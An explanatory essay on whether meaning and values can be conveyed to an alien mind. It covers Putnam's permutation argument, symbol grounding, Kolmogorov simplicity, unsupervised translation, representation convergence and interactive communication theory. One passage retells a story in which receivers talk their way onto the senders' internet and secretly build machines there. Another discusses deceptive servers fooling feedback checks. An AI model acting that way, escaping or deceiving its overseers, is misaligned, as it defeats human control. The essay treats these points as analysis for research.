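Many philosophers reply to Putnam that causes fix reference. Cats make people say "cat" and cherries do not, so "cat" refers to cats even if a shuffle would allow it to refer to something else. Button points out that this theory leaves numbers open to shuffling, because numbers cause nothing, and that it is hard to specify which causal connections count. For instance, screams and tears prompt people to say "suffer", but the word does not refer to them.

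Putnam answered that a causal theory of reference is "just more theory". If we add the sentence "a word refers to whatever causes, in the right way, people's use of it", we can reinterpret "causes" along with every other word so that the sentence stays true. Critics object that this begs the question, because on their view causation itself fixes reference, rather than the truth of a sentence containing the word "causation". According to PhilPapers' *The Model-Theoretic Argument*, much of the later debate has been about whether Putnam's reply is legitimate.

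The critics have a strong case about what the sender's words mean. Pain, injury and comfort shaped how humans use "suffer", and those connections may well give the word a definite reference. But they happened on Earth, and the receiver has only the signal. If the sender describes the connections, the receiver has to interpret that description too. Putnam's answer therefore accurately describes the sender's problem in a one-way message, even if it fails as philosophy.

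Vann McGee, whose argument Button discusses, raises a different objection based on situations that have not occurred. He requires a name to refer to the same object in every possible situation where that object exists. "Ann" then cannot mean the rock, because in a situation where the rock exists but Ann was never born, the sentence "Ann does not exist" should be true, and on the swapped reading it is false. The requirement still permits swaps between things that exist in all the same situations. McGee's requirement matters for specifications, which have to cover circumstances nobody has met, but the sender would somehow have to show the receiver what would be true in those circumstances.

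The philosopher David Lewis gave a reply in *Putnam's Paradox* (1984) that could be more useful to a receiver. He argued that some properties are more natural than others and that words tend to refer to the more natural ones. Having a positive charge is a natural property, while being either Bob or the rock is not. The University of Manchester's *Letter of the Month September 2018* notes that Lewis credited the idea to Gary Merrill, who thought Putnam's opponents should make this reply but did not endorse it himself. If the receiver also prefers natural properties, it will reject most shuffled readings without help from the sender.

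Suffering may not be very natural in this sense. *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility* explains that Lewis measured naturalness by the length of the shortest definition in perfectly natural terms, and weighed it against how well an interpretation fits. If Bob and the rock carry a positive charge and Ann does not, "has a positive charge" fits the sender's first sentence and has a far shorter definition than "can suffer" is likely to have. The sender could add sentences that rule out charge, but other properties with short definitions might then fit. Button also sees no guarantee that there is a single most natural interpretation. Even if there is one, two minds might rank properties differently.

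### Symbols that lead only to other symbols

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named this difficulty the symbol grounding problem. He asked readers to imagine learning Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese, so that each definition leads only to more definitions. Harnad thought this would be impossible for someone learning a first language, but difficult and perhaps possible for someone who already speaks another, as codebreakers have shown by deciphering ancient scripts.

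Harnad proposed grounding a small number of words in the ability to recognise things through the senses, then defining other words in terms of them. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes can learn to pick out a zebra, without ever having seen one, from the sentence "a zebra is a horse with stripes". An alien receiver is like the codebreaker in that it presumably has its own concepts with some connection to the world. The sender's definition of "suffer" would work if it were ultimately built from words the receiver could connect to those concepts, but a formal language does not show which words connect to which concepts.

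Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, proved two theorems about what can be learned from symbols alone. Others had argued that a system given only program code could never learn what the code does. One counterargument was that the checks programmers often write into their code, such as asserting that x equals 3 just after setting it to 3, give clues to what it does. Merrill and colleagues therefore let an idealised learner query whether any two expressions have the same value in a given context, and it always receives a correct answer. The learner succeeds if it can represent expressions in a way that shows which have equal values in every context.

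In the easy case, called strong transparency, an expression has the same value wherever it is valid. To learn 2 + 6, the learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, asks whether each equals 2 + 6, and records the position of the first that does. It records the same position for 8 and 4 + 4, so it can tell that all three are equal. This always works, given enough time.

Variables break strong transparency, because x can be 3 in one program and 5 in the next. Merrill and colleagues constructed a family of simple languages to show that a learner may then be unable to work out what programs mean. Each language has a secret number M, which may be infinite, and its programs check whether a given number n is less than M. If M is infinite, the answer is always "true". A learner that has asked about every n up to a million and got "true" each time cannot tell whether M is infinite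 or a million and one. However many questions it asks before it stops, some finite M fits all the answers, and if that is the real M, a learner that concluded M was infinite will be wrong about larger numbers. Merrill and colleagues compare M to a cryptographic key, since anyone who knows it can easily run every program.

The result depends on a demanding definition of success, under which the learner must be right in every context after finitely many questions. If n has an upper limit, the learner can find everything it needs about M by repeatedly halving the range, and a learner that only has to be right nearly always might simply guess that M is very large. Not every language with variables behaves like this family. Merrill and colleagues expected natural languages to be harder but proved nothing about them. In an experiment with trained models, *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language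 Models Learn Meaning* (2022) found that removing only strong transparency from a logical language substantially reduced the models' ability to reproduce its meanings. These results do not settle whether the words of today's much larger models refer to anything.

Their positive theorem also does not show that the learner can determine reference. The learner only tests whether two expressions have the same value, and replacing every value with a stand-in, as in the shuffle, leaves the results unchanged. A receiver that can run these tests could discover that "Ann" and "the one beside Bob" name the same thing and still believe that the thing is the rock.

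## How far shared simplicity and a shared world help

A receiver that finds many readings of a message can treat some as more likely than others. People who see the numbers 2, 4, 6 expect 8 next, although endless other rules fit. A reasoner's prior is the weight it gives each hypothesis before seeing the evidence, and one common prior gives more weight to hypotheses that take fewer symbols to state. Such a prior, like Lewis's preference for natural properties, helps only if the receiver and sender agree on what is simple.

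### The invariance theorem and grue

In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff and Andrey Kolmogorov independently proposed measuring simplicity by the length of computer programs. Let K_U(x) be the length, in bits, of the shortest program that makes the machine U print the string x. U must be universal, which means that it can imitate any other computer if someone supplies the right program. A string with a short program on one machine may need a longer one on another, but the invariance theorem limits the difference. For any universal machines U and V there is a constant c, independent of x, such that

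K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c

The proof is short:

1. Take the shortest program that prints x on V.
2. Write an interpreter, a program that lets U run anything written for V.
3. Put the interpreter in front of the program from step 1. U now prints x, and c is the length of the interpreter.

The same interpreter works for every x, so c does not grow with the length of the message. Suppose the receiver's prior halves with each extra bit, and the intended reading takes 200 bits more than a rival in the receiver's language. The receiver then starts with odds of 2²⁰⁰ to 1 against the intended reading. If each line of the message is half as likely under the rival as under the intended reading, 200 lines make the odds even, and further lines favour the intended reading. The sender can therefore overcome the receiver's initial preference by sending enough such lines, without knowing the receiver's language.

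However, the theorem puts no upper limit on c. Suppose the shortest program for a contrived string g on an ordinary machine V is 10,000 bits long. Another machine, U, could print g if its program starts with 1, and otherwise run the rest of the program as V would. U is universal, but g takes only one bit on U, so an interpreter that lets V run U's programs must be at least 9,999 bits long. For any distinction a sender cares about, there is a universal machine on which the wrong side has a shorter program than the right one.

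The philosopher Nelson Goodman gave the best-known example in the 1950s. He called a thing "grue" if it is green and first examined before a certain date, or if it is blue and not examined before then. Before that date, every green emerald anyone has examined is also grue, but "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" imply different colours for emeralds first examined later. "Grue" is more complicated than "green" only for a speaker who starts with "green" and "blue" and needs a date to define "grue". A speaker who starts with "grue" and "bleen", which swaps the two colours, needs a date to define "green" as grue if examined before the date and bleen otherwise.

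In a one-way message, the end of the transmission can serve as the date in Goodman's "grue" example. If the sender gives a thousand examples of creatures to which S, meant as "can suffer", applies, the examples also fit a rival meaning, on which S applies to things mentioned in the message that can suffer and to rocks that are not mentioned. More examples cannot rule out the rival meaning, because the message would mention those too, so only the receiver's prior can rule it out.

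A receiver made of ordinary matter would probably not think in a language as contrived as U. An eye can detect green with a pigment, but to detect grue it would also need a clock. Shared physics therefore gives some reason to expect the receiver to agree with us about which colour concepts are simple, much as Minsky expected every mind to come across the simplest ideas. It gives less reason to expect agreement about suffering, since nobody knows how to build a detector for it.

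### How much a strong reasoner could infer

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks people badly underestimate how much a capable receiver could learn from a little data. In his story *That Alien Message*, stars across the galaxy brighten or dim, timed so that one change reaches Earth each second. After about six weeks humanity has 4,194,304 bits, which form a grid of 256 rows and 512 columns with 32 bits in each cell. Two theories survive years of study, one that the grid is a projection of objects in a five-dimensional space and the other that it is a cellular automaton. To avoid fooling themselves, the scientists show bright students only the first 32 rows and check how well the students' theories predict the other 224. When a second grid arrives ten years later, its first 128 bits fit small movements of the five-dimensional objects and look nothing like the automaton's next step.

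Yudkowsky concludes that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis. Near the Earth's surface, relativity changes Newton's predictions by roughly one part in a billion, which is too small for any webcam to register. The superintelligence would therefore be considering relativity because of its prior, not because of any evidence from the apple.

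He also notes that one more bit cannot be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability, and that a bit carries no information about a quantity it isn't correlated with. Four million bits could therefore, in principle, single out one hypothesis among an astronomical number. But the permutation argument produces different readings under which exactly the same sentences are true. If the receiver expects the same message under each reading, no number of bits will distinguish them.

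The grids in the story also work more like film than like a formal language. They show objects in the senders' world, so the data contain traces of those objects' physics. The senders teach words only millennia later, when they appear on the film, moving objects and making signs with their tentacles to teach the word for "rock". By then the humans can work out the senders' psychology from how such creatures might have evolved. They use this knowledge to talk their way onto the senders' internet and secretly build machines in the senders' world. The humans never adopt the senders' aims, though they understand the senders very well.

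### Translation without parallel texts

A receiver with a language of its own can ask which translation of a message makes the most sense. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2022), in *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication*, worked out when this could succeed. They had whales in mind, since a human listener can record many calls but has none with a known translation. Their theory needs:

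- a collection of texts in the source language, such as transcribed whale calls;
- a family of possible translators, each of which gives every source text its own English version;
- a correct translator somewhere in the family, which they picture as a mermaid fluent in both languages;
- a prior that measures how plausible each English text is.

The learner chooses the translator whose output is most plausible overall. A language model can supply the prior probabilities used to measure plausibility. GPT-3 gave "The calf nursed from its mother" more than a thousand times the probability of the same sentence with "father". A mistranslation may be plausible in one passage but implausible in another. If a translator renders "reef" as "ocean basin", it will eventually produce text that places sea turtles at the bottom of the ocean.

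Goldwasser and colleagues analysed two simplified kinds of language. In the "knowledge graph" model, every sentence links two things, as in these statements about who eats whom:

| English | Welsh |
|---|---|
| sharks eat salmon | bwytaodd siarc eog |
| salmon eat herring | bwytaodd eog bennog |
| sharks eat sharks | bwytaodd siarc siarc |
| herring eat mysidacea | |

A reader who does not know which sentences correspond can still infer what the words mean. "Bwytaodd" occurs in every Welsh sentence, so it probably means "eat". "Siarc" is the only Welsh word that occurs twice in one sentence, and "sharks" is the only English word that does, so the two should match. "Eog" must then be salmon and "bennog" herring. This inference depends on the sentence about sharks eating sharks. Without it, the other two Welsh sentences would fit equally well if "siarc" meant salmon, "eog" herring and "bennog"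 mysidacea, which are small shrimp-like animals.

For large random graphs, with at least 99 per cent probability, the share of source texts that the chosen translator gets wrong is at most a constant multiple of

log n / (α²d) + (1/α) √(r log n / m)

Here n is the number of things the target language can name, r is the number the source language can name, d is the average number of links per thing, and m is the number of source sentences. The common ground α runs from 0, where the two languages' links are unrelated, to 1, where they agree completely. More source sentences shrink the second term towards zero but don't change the first, which only more links per thing or more common ground can reduce. If α halves, d has to quadruple to keep the first term the same.

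The "common nonsense" model assumes no grammar at all. It assumes only that some texts are absurd in both languages, such as "I died 3 times tomorrow". If α is now the fraction of texts that are absurd in both, the error is at most a constant multiple of

log |Θ| / (α min(m, |T|))

where |Θ| is the number of possible translators and |T| the number of texts in the source language. The logarithm is roughly the number of bits needed to specify a translator, so the method works when the translator is simple compared with the language. Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that, for some families of translators, no method can beat this bound by more than a constant factor.

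In both models, a richer language is easier to translate. This is a reason to send more than a few simple lines, because the irregular details a designer would leave out may be the ones that help the receiver match the words correctly. The method also has an answer to the permutation argument. The receiver keeps the meanings of its own words fixed and looks for the best match among them, so it rejects a reading on which rocks suffer if it already believes that they don't.

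Values are hard to convey to a receiver that chooses the translation it finds most plausible. If it finds it absurd to protect whatever can suffer, it will give a correct translation of that value a low score and prefer a wrong one that sounds more sensible to it. Goldwasser and colleagues' theory gives no guarantees when common ground is close to zero. They also describe two beings who talk through a faulty translator and both find the conversation natural. A receiver that can ask questions has some protection against such errors, as Cordella and Cappelli found with their invented vocabulary.

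Goldwasser and colleagues tested the bounds only on artificial languages. Project CETI, the whale research organisation that funded their work, reported in 2024 that sperm whales build their click patterns by combining a rhythm, a tempo and two kinds of finer variation, which yields many more patterns than biologists had recognised. This is encouraging under the theory, but it describes the structure of the clicks, not their meaning. In the same year another team found that wild elephants reacted more strongly to recordings of calls originally addressed to them than to others, which suggests that the calls contain something like names. The researchers had to play the calls back and watch the animals to find this out.

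Ape-language research shows the danger of accepting a translation because it sounds right. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) recounts how the chimpanzee Washoe learned 132 American Sign Language signs and signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan. She may have coined a name, or she may have signed "water" and then "bird" because she saw both. Researchers at the time tended to note the most impressive episodes without asking how often they would happen by chance. Enthusiasm faded after the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every exchange between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers and analysed the signs statistically.

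### Concepts that must translate

The invariance theorem allows two minds to compress a message equally well using different concepts. John Wentworth, an independent AI alignment researcher, has proposed that the world limits which concepts minds use. According to his natural abstraction hypothesis, for most physical systems, a short summary captures everything about the system that matters far away from it. He also proposes that humans use these summaries as everyday concepts and that a wide range of other minds would arrive at the same ones.

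Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, proved a theorem about when a concept must carry over. They consider two reasoners, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about some observations but may explain them with different hidden variables. Alice's variable is a "natural latent" if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation:** once someone knows the variable, one observation gives no further information about the other.
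- **Redundancy:** someone can work out the variable from either observation alone.

Their standard example is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium. Anyone can find the temperature from either of two distant portions of the gas, and once they know it, the molecules in one portion reveal nothing more about those in the other. Suppose Bob uses some other variable that also satisfies mediation. His variable must then account for everything the two portions have in common, including the temperature. So Bob's variable determines the temperature, even if he has never thought of temperature.

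Wentworth and Lorell also proved the converse. Bob could use the complete state of either portion as his variable, so Alice can be sure that her variable will translate only if it can be recovered from each portion separately, which is the redundancy condition. Both results hold approximately when the conditions hold approximately.

The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob already make the same predictions, so it does not solve the grue problem. It also does not determine how they label the concept. For example, a temperature scale is an equally natural latent whether it runs from hot to cold or from cold to hot. If suffering were a natural latent, Bob's model would contain the distinction between suffering and its absence, but the sender would still have to convey which distinction a symbol refers to and which side of it is suffering.

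It is also unclear whether suffering is a natural latent. An animal's cry and its limp might each show that it is in pain, and pain might explain why the two occur together. The same might be equally true of injury. If pain and injury are both natural latents over these observations, each determines the other, and the observations cannot distinguish them. But an anaesthetised animal can be injured without being in pain, and a sender who wants to prevent suffering needs the receiver to get such cases right.

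In *Alignment By Default*, Wentworth asked whether a powerful enough system would "learn human values" just by modelling its data, and put the chance that AI would become aligned this way at about 10 per cent. He has since said that the things humans care about are probably natural abstractions, but that he is undecided about human values themselves. Most civilisations probably have a concept of a sphere, but only one that dealt with humans would need a concept of the human body's shape. If human values are like the human shape, an AI system trained among humans would form a concept of them, but a distant receiver would have no reason to.

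### Whether trained models converge

Researchers can use neural networks to test whether different learners end up with similar concepts. A network turns each input into a list of numbers, called a representation or embedding. Researchers can treat these lists as points in a space and check which ones lie close together. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which is that networks converge on a shared representation of reality as they improve, even if some learn from text and others from images.

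In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) re-examined the original test, which used 1,024 images with captions from Wikipedia. For each image, a vision model finds the ten most similar images, and a language model finds the ten captions most similar to the image's own. The score is the share of neighbours the two lists have in common. One pair of models scored 13.5 per cent, compared with about 1 per cent by chance. When the researchers searched among 15 million items instead, the score fell to 0.8 per cent. That is still far above chance, but it means the two lists had almost no close neighbours in common.

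With few items to choose from, both models may pick the only other car as a car's nearest neighbour. With millions, the vision model may pick a car in the same pose while the language model picks a caption naming the same make. Agreement stayed stable as the number of items grew when Koepke and colleagues compared the nearest 1 per cent of items instead of the nearest ten items. They conclude that the models share broad categories but arrange things differently within them. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) attributes at least part of the drop in agreement to the measure, because ten neighbours cover a shorter distance when there are more points.

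Researchers also dispute whether some of the similarity is an artefact. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed that larger networks can score higher on common measures of similarity even when their representations are unrelated. They corrected for this by shuffling which image went with which caption to find the scores expected by chance. Agreement about which items are neighbours survived the correction, but the apparent convergence in overall geometry largely disappeared. Shi and colleagues reply that the correction can remove a real trend because it uses the best-matching pair of layers, and they regard global convergence as an open question.

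*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) reports agreement between models beyond close neighbours when all the points are joined into the shortest possible tree. But in the models that Shi and colleagues studied, about 88 per cent of the shared links in such trees joined a point to its nearest neighbour. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that untrained networks with random weights scored higher than trained ones on one popular measure.

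*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2026) proves that networks' representations converge under idealised conditions. The networks learn from pairs, such as two photographs or two descriptions of one scene, and give both members of a pair similar representations. If an image network and a text network learn from pairs that connect the same states of the world, their representations differ only by a rotation. If the two networks' pairs connect different states, a second theorem limits the mismatch according to how much the pairs differ. The pairs tell each network which observations belong together, so the first theorem assumes that the networks already agree about this, but an alien might group its observations differently.

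The rotation still has to be found. For a representation with 384 numbers, 384 suitable examples of the same thing in both forms are enough to find it. Such examples serve the same purpose as pointing, which a one-way message rules out.

### Translating between models without examples

If a cloud of points has an irregular enough shape, it may fit another cloud in only one way. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, used this to translate between text models without any example of the same text in both. Their method, vec2vec, learns a translation that has to meet several demands at once. The translated points must look like the target model's own points, similarities between points must stay the same, and a point translated there and back must return to where it started. They trained it on two separate sets of a million short passages from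 a collection based on Wikipedia, and then checked how often the translated point was closest to the correct one:

| Translation | Wikipedia passages | Tweets | Medical records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite to GTR | 99% | 99% | 60% |
| GTR to E5 | 84% | 53% | 1% |
| GTE to Stella | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The tweet test had 800 candidates to choose from, and the other tests had 8,192. The last row is less impressive than it looks because GTE and Stella are both built on an earlier model called BERT, and their points for the Wikipedia passages matched without any translation. Granite and GTR are built on different models from each other, and their untranslated points almost never matched.

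Accuracy was much lower with CLIP, a model trained on images as well as text, ranging from 0 to 72 per cent. Jha and colleagues also had to run the training several times and keep the best result. In one test, accuracy was 81 per cent with 50,000 passages from one of the models, but 1 per cent with 10,000.

*mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) repeated the main experiment with a simpler method that matched or exceeded vec2vec's accuracy using 60,000 passages instead of two million. The method groups each model's points into clusters, finds the pairing of clusters that best preserves the similarities between them, and computes a rotation from that pairing. Balestriero and LeCun also matched images to text without paired examples. On a test with 100 kinds of image, their system's first five guesses included the right label 64 per cent of the time, compared with at most 56 per cent in earlier work with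 language models.

These results do not contradict the permutation argument. Dar's method assumes that closeness means the same thing in both spaces, and fixing that relation rules out most permutations. The receiver of a message, by contrast, has to guess which relation a symbol stands for. A successful match also connects one model's points only to another's, so it helps with reference only if one of the models is already connected to the world.

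### From physical categories to values

Most of the models in these experiments learned from human writing. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) notes that Llama, Gemma, Mistral and OLMo were trained on overlapping collections of web pages, books and code, and calls it an open question how much of their similarity comes from shared data and how much from the shared world. Training on photographs reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because people chose what to photograph and what to put online.

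*A theory of platonic representations in language models* (Doshi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied this with artificial languages that shared abstract structure but had different words and low-level rules. Networks trained separately on two such languages developed similar geometry, and more so when the languages shared more structure. Convergence therefore requires the same underlying structure, but not the same sentences. A single network trained on both languages represented shared content along the same directions only when its training data included enough sentences that mixed the two.

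Different purposes may be less of an obstacle than Rescher's argument about different questions suggests. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026) found that networks trained on several tasks had more similar representations than networks trained on one, even when they had no task in common. *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (2026) reports a shared geometry in brains too, though it studied only humans. A rotation could translate between representations learned from brain scans of different people viewing natural images, without matched examples.

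None of these experiments gives direct evidence that convergence extends to values. They mostly test pictures, captions, encyclopaedia passages and artificial worlds. If two language models place "cruel" near "unjust", it is probably because both learned from people who use the words that way. This agreement is useful to someone who instructs a language model in English, but it is little evidence about a mind that has never met humans. Even among models trained on human data, Koepke and colleagues found agreement on broad categories but not on finer distinctions. Moral disputes often depend on fine distinctions, such as that between killing and letting die.

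A better test would use learners that had never seen human text or images. Researchers could give them different senses and tasks, place them in simulated worlds whose inhabitants can be harmed in various ways, and check whether the learners all form a concept that covers the same harms.

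## What feedback between the two sides makes possible

The receiver of a one-way message can rank its guesses but cannot ask the sender about them. Being able to ask would help it much more, and a short calculation gives a first estimate of how many questions it might need.

### Counting the questions

Suppose a sender has four symbols and four meanings, with one symbol for each meaning. There are 24 ways to pair them. If the receiver considers all 24 equally likely, it learns nothing about the meaning from seeing one symbol, because that symbol goes with each meaning in exactly six of the pairings. Landers proves this for any number of symbols, N, in *Meaning as Symmetry Breaking*. Landers also shows that the receiver needs at least log₂(N!) yes-or-no answers to be sure of identifying the right pairing among the N! possible ones, because an answer cannot be relied on to rule out more than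 half of those remaining. For four symbols, log₂(4!) is about 4.58, so the receiver needs at least five answers.

Ten thousand symbols, roughly the number of words a person might understand, require about 118,000 answers. Landers imagines a child who takes part in a thousand conversational turns a day. If one turn in ten gave the equivalent of a clear yes or no, the child would have enough answers after a little over three years.

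The assumption that all pairings are equally likely is very artificial, and Landers accepts that real language is nothing like this. Three pulses, for example, are a more natural sign for three than for seven. The first result also covers only a single symbol. A newspaper cryptogram, which replaces each letter of the alphabet with another, has about 4 × 10²⁶ possible pairings, yet people solve it without asking anyone because some letters and combinations are more common than others. Landers's claim that one-way messages cannot create meaning is therefore too strong. As with the shuffled readings, a long message leaves the pairing completely open only if the receiver would consider the message equally likely under every pairing.

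### Alice and Bob

Juba and Sudan asked what two sides could achieve by talking if neither knew the other's language. In their story, an extraterrestrial, Alice, contacts a human, Bob, by radio. Bob's goal is to get the right answers to a problem that is too hard for his own computer. Juba and Sudan did not require him to learn what Alice's words mean, because mix-ups like the one between "left" and "right" can go unnoticed.

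Suppose Bob asks for the factors of 8,051 and Alice sends 1010011 and 1100001. If he reads these as binary numbers with the most significant digit first, they are 83 and 97, whose product is 8,051. If he reads them with the least significant digit first, they are 101 and 67, whose product is 6,767. Bob can reject the second reading by multiplying. He could do the same with a number so large that he would never have found the factors himself.

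Juba and Sudan call Alice helpful if some efficient Bob could get the right answers from her, whatever anyone had said to her before. Efficient means that his running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. The earlier conversation matters because a Bob who is still guessing will say many wrong things before he says a right one. A universal Bob gets the right answers efficiently from every helpful Alice, and the probability that any Alice, helpful or not, leads him to a wrong answer is at most one in three.

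Their universal Bob works like this:

1. List every possible program for putting questions to Alice and interpreting her replies.
2. Run one of the programs for a limited time, with the option of returning to it later for longer.
3. Use the interpreted replies to try to prove that a particular answer is correct.
4. If the proof passes Bob's checks, accept the answer. If it fails, go on to the next program.

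Many problems have no short evidence like a pair of factors, so Bob has to cross-examine Alice in what computer scientists call an interactive proof. A colour-blind man can use the same idea to check a friend's claim that two otherwise identical balls differ in colour. He hides the balls, either swaps them or leaves them alone, then shows them again and asks whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, the friend would have about a one in a million chance of answering correctly 20 times in a row.

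Juba and Sudan proved that a universal Bob exists for the hardest problems in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. One of these hardest problems is deciding which player can force a win from a given position in the board game Hex, on a board of any size. Every PSPACE problem has an interactive proof, and working out Alice's replies in such a proof is itself a PSPACE problem. Bob can therefore translate each step of the proof into the one kind of question that a helpful Alice can answer.

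No Bob can be universal for problems outside PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. If no Alice could mislead a particular Bob, a computer could find the right answers within that memory limit by calculating how he would respond to the most persuasive Alice possible, so the problem would be in PSPACE. For any harder problem, then, some Alice can mislead him. Juba and Sudan make this Alice helpful by having her answer truthfully whenever a question begins with a long row of zeros. Someone who knew about the zeros would get the right answers from her, but the row is longer than any question Bob asks, so she still misleads him.

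Bob may succeed without understanding much of Alice's language. In *Communication Amid Uncertainty*, Sudan compares him to a tourist who asks for directions in a city whose language he does not speak. The tourist can try one interpretation after another, as long as he recognises his destination when he gets there. He can learn only the words people use when giving directions. Teaching Bob the word "cruelty" would therefore require a task that he would fail if he misunderstood the word.

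The search can also be extremely slow. Suppose Alice ignores every question that does not begin with a secret string of k bits. She still counts as helpful, because someone who knew the string would get answers. But Bob learns from her silence only that his latest guess was wrong, so he may have to try all 2ᵏ strings. At one guess per second, that would take up to about twelve days if k is 20 and about 35,000 years if k is 40. Juba and Sudan proved that no universal Bob can avoid this exponential growth unless he could already solve PSPACE problems efficiently without Alice.

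### Sensing

*A Theory of Goal-Oriented Communication* (Goldreich, Juba and Sudan, 2011) extended this approach to goals of any kind. The theory has a user with a goal, a server that may be able to help, and an imaginary referee who watches the world and decides whether the user has succeeded. For example, the user might be a computer that has to print a document, and the server a printer whose format the computer was not programmed to use. The referee compares the printed page with the document.

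Because the user may never hear the referee's verdict, it needs sensing, the ability to tell whether the exchange is achieving its goal. Sensing must be safe, meaning that the user gets a warning whenever the exchange is failing, and viable, meaning that some way of dealing with the server makes the warnings stop. Juba points out in *Compatibility among Diversity* that a sensor that always reports success is viable but not safe, while one that always reports failure is safe but not viable.

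Goldreich and colleagues proved that a user whose sensing is safe and viable with every server in a class can achieve its goal with any of them. The user acts on one interpretation until it gets a warning, then tries the next. For goals with a definite end, a user that can succeed with all the servers must also have such sensing available. In an endless series of tasks where any finite number of failures is acceptable, some users can succeed without meaningful feedback, although they may fail a very large number of times first.

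The reader of a one-way message can sometimes check its progress in mathematics. Juba and Sudan suggest that Alice could send Bob a function, one of its outputs, and then the input that produced it. Bob could not have found the input himself, but he can check it, and he learns that the message contains puzzles and their solutions. He cannot check in this way whether "suffer" refers to Ann or to the rock.

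### Cheaper searches

In *Efficient Semantic Communication via Compatible Beliefs* (2010), Juba and Sudan tried to shorten the search. They compared how a server's designer expects users to behave with how users expect they will need to behave. Suppose the user assigns probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 per cent to three possible protocols, and the designer assigns them 10, 30 and 60 per cent. The agreement between the two sides is the sum of the smaller figures for each protocol, which is 10 + 30 + 20 = 60 per cent.

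The user can then succeed in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of T divided by the agreement, where T is the average time the server needs with the users it was built for. So modest agreement is enough. If the user considers all 20-bit passwords equally likely and the server accepts only one, the agreement is about one in a million and the search is slow again. A user with two theories of what the server would find natural, and unsure which is right, can give half the weight to each, which slows the search by only a constant factor. Someone who doesn't know which concepts an alien finds simple could sensibly hedge in the same way.

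Juba and Sudan also described a server that could quickly help an exponentially large number of different users. But each user must first describe its problem in a fixed universal language, so the two sides already share part of the common language they were supposed to lack. In his later survey, Juba acknowledged that nobody yet knew how to build servers that work well with natural families of users on interesting goals.

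More informative feedback can save even more time. Someone guessing a number between one and a million may need a million guesses if told only "right" or "wrong", but needs at most 20 if told "too high" or "too low". Juba expects that many practical systems could provide this richer feedback.

### When the goal is a value

A person who instructs an AI system uses their own judgement to assess the results. Feedback is very useful when people find it easier to recognise a good result than to define one. Someone who can't say what makes a letter of condolence tactful can still reject three drafts and accept the fourth.

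But feedback cannot correct a mistake that nobody notices. Suppose a carer tells a machine to relieve a patient's pain and judges its success by the patient's cries and movements. A drug that paralyses the patient without dulling the pain would pass this test as easily as a painkiller, so the carer would approve it every time. Bob could check the factors by multiplying them, without trusting Alice or his interpretation of her, but values have no independent check of this kind. The carer might discover the mistake by measuring the patient's heart rate, or by asking about the pain once the drug had worn off, but would still have to judge which measurements and answers indicate suffering.

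A theorem in Juba's survey makes the requirement look even harder to meet. If sensing is safe with every server that could help someone achieve the goal, it is safe with every server, including deceptive ones. This is because, much as in the trick with the zeros, a designer can make a deceptive server helpful to somebody else without changing how it treats this user. A person who wanted to rely on feedback with every potentially helpful AI system would therefore need judgement that no system could fool. People who know something about how a system works can manage with less reliable judgement, because they have fewer possibilities to guard against.

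The universal strategy also learns by failing. Goldreich and colleagues count an endless series of tasks as a success if the failures eventually stop, and they assume that the server can still help after any earlier mistakes. These conditions suit printing, where a page can be printed again, better than medicine, where a wrong interpretation might kill the patient.

### Learning goals by interaction

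Many researchers use assistance games, also called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, to study how an AI system could learn a person's goals. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced the model in 2016. A human and an assistant receive the same reward, but only the human knows what it depends on, so the assistant has to infer this from what the human does. Adoption is therefore an assumption of the model, since the assistant already pursues the human's goal and only has to find out what it is.

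In the best strategies, the human acts partly to teach, and the robot treats each action as a deliberate clue, much as Freudenthal expected his receivers to look for the intention behind his examples. A robot can't work out such strategies in full fast enough while it is operating. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) gives an exact solution for a class of problems in which a single step can resolve everything the robot is unsure about.

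*AssistanceZero* (2025) tested a much larger game in which an assistant helps to build structures in Minecraft without seeing the plan. If all of the roughly 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans were equally likely, the assistant would need about 1,329 yes-or-no answers to identify the right one. In practice, it did about 27 per cent of the building while its partner took an average of 158 actions. The structures in the test were new to the assistant, but plans follow patterns, and it had learned some of these in training. Its partner was a program trained to imitate humans, so the result depends on how well the program imitates them.

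*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gave the first efficient learning methods with proven guarantees for a repeated version of the game. In each round, the human sees the current preference and acts, the assistant sees only the action and responds, and both then see the reward. Suppose the human sometimes wants tea and sometimes coffee, and can only raise the left or right hand. Either hand could stand for tea. If the human raises the left hand, the assistant brings tea, and both see a high reward, they can start to use the left hand to mean tea.

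The number of possible codes grows very quickly. With ten preferences and five actions for each side, there are about 30 billion pairs of strategies. Over many rounds, the methods of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues earn at least about 63 per cent (1 − 1/e) of what the best fixed pair would have earned. No efficient method can guarantee more unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false. Halving the average shortfall from this level takes roughly 16 times as many rounds, or about four times as many if the two sides start with a shared table that translates sequences of human actions into strategies for the assistant.

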